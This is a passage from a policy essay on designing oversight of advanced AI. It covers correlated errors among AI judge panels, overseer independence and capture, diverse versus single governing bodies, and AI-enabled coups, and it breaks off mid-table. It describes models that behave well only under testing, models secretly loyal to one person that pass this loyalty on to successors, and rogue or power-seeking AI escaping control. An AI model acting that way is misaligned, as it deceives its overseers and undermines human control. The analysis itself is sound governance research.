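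Additional judges contribute less information when their errors are correlated. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the judges provide about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas the Condorcet jury theorem implies that a large majority of independent and fairly accurate voters is almost always right.

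Kohli measured majority votes, but only one overseer needs to raise a danger for it to be detected. The panel's vote was right on 72% of questions, about the same as its best member, but at least one of the nine members gave the right answer on 95%. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since there were only three options. An overseer who investigates lone objections could still find flaws that a majority vote would miss, but would also have more false alarms to deal with.

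More recent models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

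Hossain and colleagues found a way to reduce the problem. Adding five weaker models that anyone can download to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel's votes were 71% accurate, compared with 68% for the three rival models. On a general set it did slightly worse than they did, at 91.5% to 93.3%, because the added models made many more mistakes. The best panel for an overseer therefore depends on the task.

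None of these four studies measured how well models detect catastrophic dangers, so the exact figures may not apply to them. The risk could be greater where AI also does the work being inspected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI writes, defends and tests. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, it can introduce a flaw, miss it in review and never test for it.

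### What makes overseers independent

Separate employers do not guarantee independent judgement. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked 3,000 miles apart, and the models that Hossain and colleagues tested came from competing companies. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers do not leave diversity to chance. They look for causes that could make several parts fail together, and change the design to remove them. People designing oversight could do the same with five things that overseers may share:

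- **Methods.** If every overseer questions the model and grades its answers, a model that behaves well only under testing could fool them all. One overseer could instead study the model's internal workings, and another could investigate incidents after release.
- **Data.** At least one overseer should run its own tests, in case the developer's results contain a mistake or omission.
- **Staff.** People who trained together or came from the same company may overlook the same things. Differences in outlook may also affect what they look for.
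- **Funding.** A tester who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to keep quiet, and so does every other tester in that position. A contractor that works for several developers can also carry one blind spot to all of them.
- **Access.** Overseers who see only the version of a model that the developer chooses to show them will all miss what it leaves out. If the developer can withdraw access from any of them, they may all avoid the same awkward questions.

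Overseers can also measure how independent they are. Bunn recommends mock attacks to test how the size of a guard force affects its performance, and Hossain and colleagues use a small set of examples with known answers to find mistakes that judges share. Suppose someone plants 100 known flaws in a test system, and two overseers working separately each find 70. If their mistakes are independent, about 9 flaws should get past both of them. If they share the 20% blind spot from the earlier example, about 21 will.

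Testing overseers with planted dangers works only for dangers that somebody already knows how to plant. Rare failures are even harder to test for. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when software must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. The same difficulty applies to overseers looking for a flaw that could kill everyone, because nobody can observe a series of such failures and count how often all the overseers missed the warning signs.

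## Should the overseers differ in ideology, politics and culture?

People give three reasons for choosing overseers with different politics and cultures. Such overseers may know different things, may want different things, and may be harder for a government or company to pressure all at once. These reasons are easy to confuse, but each depends on a different kind of variety among the overseers.

Overseers know different things when they differ in training, methods and information. A virologist and a software engineer will notice different dangers even if they vote for the same party. But an American and a Chinese engineer may miss the same flaw if they read the same papers and run the same tests. Ideological diversity helps overseers notice more dangers only when it changes what they look for. For example, someone who distrusts the police may be quicker to ask how officers could misuse a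 model.

Whether the overseers' interests differ depends on what each gains from a release. In the earlier model, the risk of catastrophe gives each party an expected loss of 5. Suppose A gains 8 from a military system and its rival B loses 3 by falling behind. B would want more than 8 to consent and A could offer at most 3, so they cannot make a deal. B would also object to a perfectly safe system, because it would still lose 3, so no one could tell from B's refusal any longer whether a system was dangerous. If the system were safe, A could buy B's consent for anything between 3 and 8.

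How well overseers resist pressure depends on who appoints them, pays them and can dismiss them. Suppose three overseers must all approve a release, and a company has an independent 10% chance of capturing each one, meaning that the overseer serves the company instead of the public. The company then has a 0.1% chance of capturing all three. But if one president can dismiss all three, and the company has a 10% chance of winning over the president, its chance of capturing all three is at least 10%, however much they differ in expertise.

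| Pair of overseers | Do they know different things? | Do they want different things? | Could one leader pressure both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and energy departments of one government | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AI testing institutes of two allies | Not much, if they use similar tests | Partly | Perhaps, if one ally depends on the other |
| AI testing institutes of two rivals | Not much, if they use similar tests | Yes, especially on military uses | Probably not |

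Overseers in one country can also answer to different people. Delaware and California each elect their own attorney general by popular vote, so the US president could not dismiss the two who set terms for OpenAI. But both were Democrats at the time, and their party could have influenced them both.

### A theorem about diverse problem-solvers

Advocates of diversity often cite a 2004 paper by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who built a model of groups searching for the best answer to a problem. The possible answers are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has a rule made of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule (3, 7, 10) checks the point 3 steps ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with 7 and 10 steps, and repeats this until none of the three leads to a higher value. *Multiple diversity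 concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that in a group, another solver takes over whenever one gets stuck, and the group stops when nobody can improve the answer.

Each solver has one of 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible rules. In one set of simulations, a team of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, while a team of ten solvers chosen at random reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

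Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group, drawn from a large enough pool of candidates, will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that solvers never make an answer worse, that no single solver always finds the best answer, that one solver is better than all the others, and that somebody in the population can improve any answer short of the best. A huge pool contains many copies of the best solver, so the group of the best individuals consists of these copies and gets stuck wherever one of them would. The random group contains somebody who can help at each sticking point.

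In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once repaired, because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. She also argued that the simulations showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the random groups' success. Thompson's complaint about triviality is harder to answer. The repaired theorem is true, but anyone who applies it to a real committee must show that some member can help wherever the others get stuck, which is usually the point in dispute.

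The simulation results also depend on the type of problem. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in 2019 that when neighbouring points had similar values, so that skill at one problem carried over to the next, groups of the best solvers could outperform diverse ones. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, and ability mattered more for difficult technical problems. Judging a dangerous AI system involves both technical problems, such as finding out whether it can escape its test environment, and estimates, such as the chance that it would later cause a disaster.

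Hong and Page's solvers also agree about which answers are better. They differ only in how they search, which is close to a difference in expertise. Overseers with different ideologies may disagree about what counts as a good answer, a case the theorem does not cover.

*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulates people who solve problems and learn from their neighbours. Mixing people of different abilities worked best at every stage. But in the long run, groups did better when people with similar knowledge stayed together, because this maintained different bodies of knowledge across the network. If real institutions work the same way, several agencies with their own traditions may preserve more variety than one mixed committee whose members gradually come to think alike.

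### Wikipedia editors, jurors and work teams

The best-known evidence on politically mixed groups comes from Wikipedia. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) studied more than 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. The researchers scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) according to how much text the editor had added to articles on American liberalism and conservatism. They measured a team's polarisation by the variance of its editors' scores and used an algorithm to grade each article's quality.

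More polarised teams produced better articles, even after the researchers controlled for article length, the number of editors and edits, and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles, and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science. But a one-unit rise is very large, because the variance of scores between −1 and +1 cannot exceed 1, and it was only 0.04 across all editors of political articles. If the regression used this scale, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds by about 12% for political articles.

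Discussion pages suggest how the mixed teams worked. The teams argued more but with less abuse, covered fewer topics in more varied language, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. Balance seemed to matter, since conflicts were more bitter and often ended with a ban when a lone editor challenged a like-minded community. An oversight board with one dissenter from a rival country might have the same trouble.

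The editors chose their own articles and colleagues, so people who can work with opponents may simply write better. Shi and colleagues accept that randomly assigned teams might not show the effect. Their measure of politics was also rough, and correlated at only about 0.35 with the party that 28 surveyed editors said they supported. Wikipedia's editors can correct a mistake the next day, and moderators can lock a page or ban a disruptive editor. Nobody can ban a state that behaves badly on an international board, and a mistake about a fatal release might leave no time to correct it.

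In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Samuel Sommers set the racial makeup of about 30 mock juries of six people. Some were all white, and others had four white and two black members. He showed them a summary of a trial in which a black man faced charges of sexual assault. The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-white juries. They also discussed more facts of the case (about 30 against 26) and made fewer factual errors (about 4 against 7).

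Some of the improvement came from the white jurors. Those in mixed juries raised more facts and made fewer mistakes than those in all-white juries, perhaps because they expected others to challenge them. An American tester might likewise be more careful before presenting results to Chinese colleagues. But Sommers varied race in a case where race was relevant, and did not test ideology. His jurors also all heard the same evidence and had no government telling them how to vote.

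The average effect across many kinds of teams is much smaller. Günter Stahl and colleagues combined 108 studies of more than 10,000 teams in 2010 and found that cultural diversity had no overall effect on performance. Culturally mixed teams tended to be more creative but had more conflict and were less close-knit. In a 2024 analysis of more than 600 reports, Lukas Wallrich and colleagues found that demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were each positively correlated with performance, but all at less than 0.1. At 0.1, a team of above-average diversity would perform above average about 53% of the time, if both measures follow a normal distribution.

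These averages give little reason to expect a mixed panel to judge rare disasters much better than a uniform one. They don't prove that diversity is useless for that purpose, because they include many ordinary tasks in which nobody needs to challenge a powerful colleague.

### Resisting capture

Between at least 2011 and 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. The Serbian edition faced similar threats but largely avoided capture. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed people from both communities to find out why. One Serbian editor said, "We were always a mixed bunch," and thought this had helped people intervene before conflicts escalated. Another remembered an even split between liberals and right-wingers.

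The researchers put more weight on other causes. They thought the Croatian edition was a valuable target, gave newcomers few routes to power, and relied on personal relationships instead of formal rules. The Serbian edition at first made anyone who had edited for a month an administrator. On the Croatian edition, for a time, almost the only active person who could appoint others was one administrator, and the ruling group gave its friends the job of detecting fake accounts. Many other editors then left.

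The Croatian administrators' uniformity was therefore partly a result of the capture. A government could make a mixed oversight board uniform in the same way, by replacing its critics one at a time, so members with different politics protect the board only if no single faction controls appointments. Two encyclopedias are too few to show how much each cause mattered, but Kharazian and colleagues document people trying for years to take over an institution, which the team studies do not.

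### Agreement about disasters

Overseers with different ideologies also have to agree on something before they can act. Critch and Krueger observe that people disagree about what it would mean for AI to serve all of humanity, but nearly everyone thinks a world in which humans cannot survive would be bad. A communist, a libertarian and a religious conservative want different societies, but all of those societies depend on human survival. A committee may therefore find it easier to agree on what it must prevent than on the future it wants.

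Ideology can still affect how much risk people accept. During the Cold War, some Americans said they would rather be "dead than red". Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction may accept a high risk of extinction to prevent it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety test how far Chinese and Western scientists can agree. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the dialogues in 2023. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that participants at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, called for "red lines" that AI development should not cross. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes their warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The red lines covered AI systems that copy or improve themselves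 without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their developers.

Six months later in Venice, the scientists asked states to prepare for AI emergencies, require developers to demonstrate safety, and fund independent research on verifying developers' claims, according to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024). A fourth meeting followed in Shanghai in 2025, and a fifth in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the London statement in Chinese and English. The statement predicts that within a year, groups and individuals with few resources will gain some cyberattack abilities that only states have had. It calls for governments and developers to set thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and to write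 these into a legal agreement. It also calls for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

This is more specific than many diplomatic texts, but it leaves the hardest decisions open. The scientists did not say where the thresholds should be, or what should happen if American and Chinese testers disagreed about whether a model had crossed one. They recommended that leading countries each develop their own ability to test models, which would produce several overseers rather than one shared body. They concentrated on criminals, terrorists and other groups outside government, whom both states already fear, and did not ask either state to give up its own AI-assisted cyberattacks.

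The participants had also chosen to attend meetings about extreme risks from AI, and many came back. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Geoffrey Hinton of the last two. The series therefore shows that worried scientists can agree across a political divide, but not that typical American and Chinese officials would. Most of the best-known signatories also work in the same discipline, so they may share its blind spots.

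The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks) had signatories with a wider range of politics. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as Bengio and Hinton. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. People who disagreed about much else could sign the statement in part because it was short. It didn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

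None of these signatures binds a state. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which Yao and other Chinese and Western experts signed, says the signatories' employers have not necessarily endorsed it. Governments may also have different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions received before one 2026 meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

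### The costs of including opponents

Rivals on a shared board may spend their time studying each other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that when the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety in May 2026, former American officials saw them as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese negotiator who reads this has a reason to reveal less. Scientific contacts can suffer too. According to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, several Chinese scientific bodies shunned the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI research meeting, after it turned away papers from some Chinese scholars because of US sanctions.

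Even rivals in the same country find mutual inspection difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Competitors are motivated inspectors, but each would have to worry about what the other did with its findings.

Diverse groups can also agree by keeping their statements vague. Delegates from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai in July. The chair's statement called for "the right balance between development and security". Few would oppose that goal, but it would not help an inspector decide whether to stop a model.

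Choosing people to represent a country or party can mean passing over more competent candidates. This matters less if each overseer can raise an alarm alone, because a weaker one with an unrelated method can still help. In a majority vote, however, several weak members could outvote the experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reduced the problem by having 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate someone to an advisory panel, while independent experts had the final say over the text. This worked for a summary of evidence, but governments might be less willing to let experts decide whether to stop a model.

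Some members may not want the institution to succeed. One administrator of Croatian Wikipedia blocked an editor who had complained of its far-right bias, citing the policy against hate speech. A hostile member of an AI board could similarly demand endless evidence in the name of rigour, or accuse every critic of leaking secrets.

### Would a narrow mandate help?

Supporters of diverse oversight can reply that the overseers need to agree on very little. A board could have power only to consider whether a model crosses a few red lines, and none over free speech, jobs or trade. Its members would then have less to fight over, vague statements would be less useful, and governments could require nominees to know how to test for the listed dangers.

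This reply works best when a test can settle the question. American and Chinese engineers could put a model on an isolated network and see whether it copied itself to another machine. They would not need to trust each other's reports if both could watch the test and repeat it.

It works less well when members have to predict what a system will do after release. In a project the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the risk for about two months. They could all agree that an existential catastrophe would be bad. But at the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%. Neither group had moved far. A board divided like this would still deadlock even if it had a rule to stop any system with a risk above 1%.

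Narrow rules also need interpretation. The Beijing red line against AI improving itself makes an exception for changes that humans approve. Suppose a model writes most of the code for its successor, and an engineer approves each change after a few seconds. Members might disagree about whether this counts as human approval, and each might favour the reading that suits their own country's developers. Members hostile to the whole project could exploit the same ambiguity.

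A narrow mandate also weakens part of the case for ideological diversity. If the question is whether a model copied itself, a conservative and a socialist with the same training should get the same answer, so their political differences add little knowledge. It would still be useful to have engineers who answer to rival governments, because a government that wanted to hide the result would have to silence its rival's engineers as well as its own. This safeguard depends less on the engineers' beliefs than on whether each side's engineers can publish the result without the other side's permission.

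## Would it be safer to put one body in charge?

A board of rivals could be arguing about what a red line means while a dangerous system spreads. In an invented example, a rogue AI controls 100 computers and doubles that number every six hours. An official who can act alone and decides within six hours faces 200 computers, while a committee that takes three days faces 409,600. In a real case, the US government suspended Fable 5 with a single order.

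A single body also makes it clear who is responsible. If five agencies each approve part of a release that goes wrong, each can blame the others.

A single body would also make it harder for developers to escape strict rules by moving to another country. Suppose ten countries could host a frontier developer, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its rules strict. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a developer looking for a lenient country would probably find one. National overseers can stop only the projects they have power over, and one remaining project might be enough to kill everyone.

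These arguments are for a single overseer, but some of the best-known proposals would also make that body the only developer of advanced AI, which brings different dangers.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting one body in charge of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

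Much of the reasoning came from an American report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen earlier that year. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors visiting a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended. If the Authority alone could run such plants, any other plant would be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it.

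Baruch added that no country should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to keep the veto and have countries destroy their bombs before setting up controls. Baruch's plan, which put controls first, would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. The Americans, in turn, would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check whether others were cheating.

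The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have refused any plan that kept him from getting a bomb, so the failure doesn't prove that such an authority is impossible. But a body that can overrule the great powers needs their consent to exist, and each has a reason to delay until the others give something up.

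### The singleton and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea a "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). He defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI could be a singleton. A singleton could end arms races because nobody could defy it, but for the same reason people might never be able to remove a bad one.

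Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to want something like a singleton anyway. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials, a few angry people could have destroyed many cities.

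Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and some people would cause destruction if they could. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so his argument covers many disasters short of extinction.

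He considers two main remedies, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Policing could stop a lone terrorist, and each country could in principle do its own, though a country that refused would endanger the rest. Policing would not help if two states were each tempted to strike first, because the danger would come from the governments themselves. The risk of a first strike is therefore a better argument for a single world authority than the risk of terrorism.

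Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is certainly true, and he accepts that both remedies could help a tyrant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same problem with AI surveillance. Such surveillance could help catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup, but it could also help people who already hold power make their views permanent.

### One laboratory for the whole world

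*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution similar to Baruch's Authority for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Only MAGIC would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training models above a computation limit. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which a US executive order of the same year required developers to report their plans.

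Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs above the limit and would check one another's enforcement. Later they would track AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. As developers learned to do more with less computation, MAGIC would lower the limit. According to the proposal, a ban is needed because a system could improve too quickly during training for a later audit to be enough.

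MAGIC would first try to build models that were as capable as existing ones and that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) presents the consortium as a form of democratic oversight, because work would go ahead only once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe.

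Secrecy would make that oversight difficult. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including many countries conflicts with keeping dangerous research secure. They suggest letting many countries join the ban but only a few join the most advanced research. Most members would then give up their own frontier AI without being able to see what the consortium was building. The consortium would also employ the leading experts and forbid them to do similar work after leaving, so outsiders might lack the skill to check its claims.

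Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be somewhat less secure. They set aside whether governments would agree to the plan, but they think a few countries could start with national bans and then build a treaty.

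### Slow to build and hard to change

A single international body might decide quickly once it exists, but governments could take years to create it. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this trade-off in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. One of their examples is the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took effect in 2005, eight years after governments adopted it.

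They find advantages in a central body. It has more political weight than a scattered group of small ones. It also saves governments the expense of sending delegates to many overlapping meetings, which particularly helps poorer countries take part.

But a central body may fail to adapt when the technology changes, or a special interest may take it over. Its founders also have to choose between strict rules, which may keep important countries out, and rules that everyone will accept, which may achieve little.

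When there are several bodies, governments can choose the one that suits them. This can weaken rules, but it can also let governments get around stalled talks. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with slow UN talks on landmines negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it in 1997. With only one forum, they would have had to wait for the countries that objected.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They studied international agreements in general, so their evidence is more useful for understanding how such bodies form and change over time than how well one would judge a dangerous model.

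### When committees cannot act

Some AI safety researchers doubt that governments will build a competent institution in time. They would prefer worldwide cooperation but expect committees to perform badly. They conclude that whoever first builds a very powerful AI may have to use it to prevent a catastrophe, which is the "pivotal act" that Critch criticised.

They think this group should stop the immediate danger and then hand decisions about what the future looks like to a process in which people's values can keep developing, as they have since Roman times. They are hopeful that it would, because a group that could build such an AI safely would have to be unusually careful, and they think careful people would see why they should give up the power.

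But being good at engineering is weak evidence that someone will give up power. Nobody outside the group could enforce a promise to do so, because a group able to stop every other AI project could probably also stop anyone who tried. The group might also be wrong that there was an emergency. Even if committees often fail, it doesn't follow that a small group acting in secret would do better.

### Error and capture

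If a single body is wrong, there may be nobody able to correct it. In 1948, with Stalin's support, Soviet authorities made Trofim Lysenko's rejection of modern genetics official doctrine. Geneticists lost their jobs, and the doctrine lasted until the mid-1960s. Soviet scientists could at least see that genetics was succeeding abroad. If a world authority had imposed the same doctrine, no laboratory would have been free to show that it was wrong.

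Such errors can be hard to recognise even afterwards. In an online discussion about centralising AI, one commenter claimed that decades of public funding for nuclear fusion had gone to a single type of reactor, and that this had held the field back. Another replied that the real obstacles were magnets and materials, and that fusion became centralised because it was difficult. It is hard to tell who is right because there are few well-funded alternatives to compare.

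A company or another narrow interest can also capture a single body. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them. If a lenient rule cost 100 million people $10 each and earned one company $500 million, the public would lose twice what the company gained. But the company could spend millions lobbying for the rule, while hardly anyone would spend a day fighting to save $10.

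An overseer can be captured without bribes if it depends on the developer for information, hires the developer's former staff, or employs people who hope to work there next. In a 1999 model, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that dividing a regulator can make corrupt deals harder to arrange, because each half has only part of the information about a company and so has less to offer.

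A company would have more to gain from capturing a single overseer of every AI developer in the world than from capturing one of several national overseers. Suppose capturing an overseer costs a company 25. If each of five national overseers controls a market worth 20 to the company, capturing any one of them would lose money. If one overseer controls all five markets, the company gains 100 for the same 25. But journalists and legislators can watch one important agency more closely than five obscure ones, which might make it more expensive to capture.

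### How AI could make a coup easier

Somebody could also seize a central body by force or deception. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

They begin by noting that a coup today needs soldiers to follow illegal orders and officials to keep working for the new rulers. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed. Suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Real people influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but plots that need fewer people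 have fewer chances to fail.

A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe how the head of an AI company, or someone else with enough access to its training process, could build a model that behaves normally in tests but is secretly loyal to that person. If developers used the model to help build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on to them. Years later, armies and ministries might rely on systems that share it. The plotters might not need to control every weapon, because some coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside.

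Their third concern is exclusive access. If only one project had AI that was better than any human at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design, its leaders could use huge numbers of copies to seek power. Their opponents would have no comparable AI to help them detect or resist the plan.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies similar reasoning to models that companies use internally before anyone outside has seen them. A company could gain intelligence and cyberwarfare abilities that normally belong to states, without a state's democratic checks. It might also gain power over a government without intending to, if officials came to depend on its systems for critical operations.

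Earlier dictators had to worry about their supporters changing sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI with permanent values could remove this worry, so a regime might last indefinitely.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for developers and governments:

- Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, and enforce rules against staff misusing them.
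- Independent experts should audit models for secret loyalties, and strong security should prevent anyone from tampering with training.
- Developers should share their most advanced capabilities with several groups, so that no one has exclusive access.
- Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

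Most of these safeguards need someone outside the leader's control to carry them out. They also have drawbacks. A model can refuse to assist a coup only if it can recognise one, and people often disagree about whether an emergency order is legal. Sharing a dangerous capability makes it harder for one group to dominate but gives more people the chance to misuse it.

A dictatorship would not necessarily threaten human survival. But a commenter on the coup report pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI, because they have removed the people who could have controlled it. If the AI had its own goals, it could then take power for itself.

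### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging the West's AGI projects into one, probably close to the US government, with keeping several competing ones. Hadshar and Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A single project would slow the race between Western developers, in which each neglects safety to stay ahead. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be modest, because regulation could also slow the race and teams inside one project might still compete. Competition can also improve safety if developers inspect one another's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. One commenter had seen little sign of this and doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to rivals.

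The effect on the race with China is less clear. Combining all the West's chips might give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow a big project. And if its founders had justified it as a way to beat China, politicians might find it hard to pause even with a large lead.

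A single project would concentrate power in several ways. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, which would make each less able to check the other. Rules could limit these effects, but Forethought's comparison notes that a powerful project might ignore the rules, whereas competitors would keep up their pressure regardless.

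Hadshar and Davidson also find the overall effect of centralising on model theft unclear. Their best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they call this very uncertain. They think doing either arrangement well matters more than which one is chosen.

Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends partly on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but add 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 8%, centralising cuts it by 2 points, less than the 3 it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 40%, centralising cuts it by 10 points, which is more than it adds. Someone concerned only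 with human survival would also give dictatorship less weight than Hadshar and Davidson, who count the loss of a free and varied future as well as extinction.

#### More projects, more gambles

In the most developed objection in the comments, each AGI project is a draw from Bostrom's urn that might produce a misaligned system, and one bad draw could be enough to destroy humanity. If each project has an independent 5% chance of disaster, five projects carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The risk rises with the number of projects even if they agree about the danger and don't race, so this differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors goes ahead.

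In reply, another commenter suggested that one good project might save everyone, for example by finding a way to align AI and sharing it. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of building a safe system. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Five projects are therefore much safer than one if a single good system can protect the world from the bad ones, but much more dangerous if a single bad system is enough to destroy it.

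The two commenters therefore disagreed mainly about whether attack is easier than defence. The first pointed out that humans are easy to kill and threaten, and that most defences strong enough to work look like central control. The second thought a good project could win for the next few years, but this might change once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

#### What carries over to overseers

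Hadshar and Davidson compare having one developer with having several, so only some of their reasoning applies to overseers. The table compares their single project with a single Western overseer that licenses several developers.

| Effect | One developer | One overseer, several developers |
|---|---|---|
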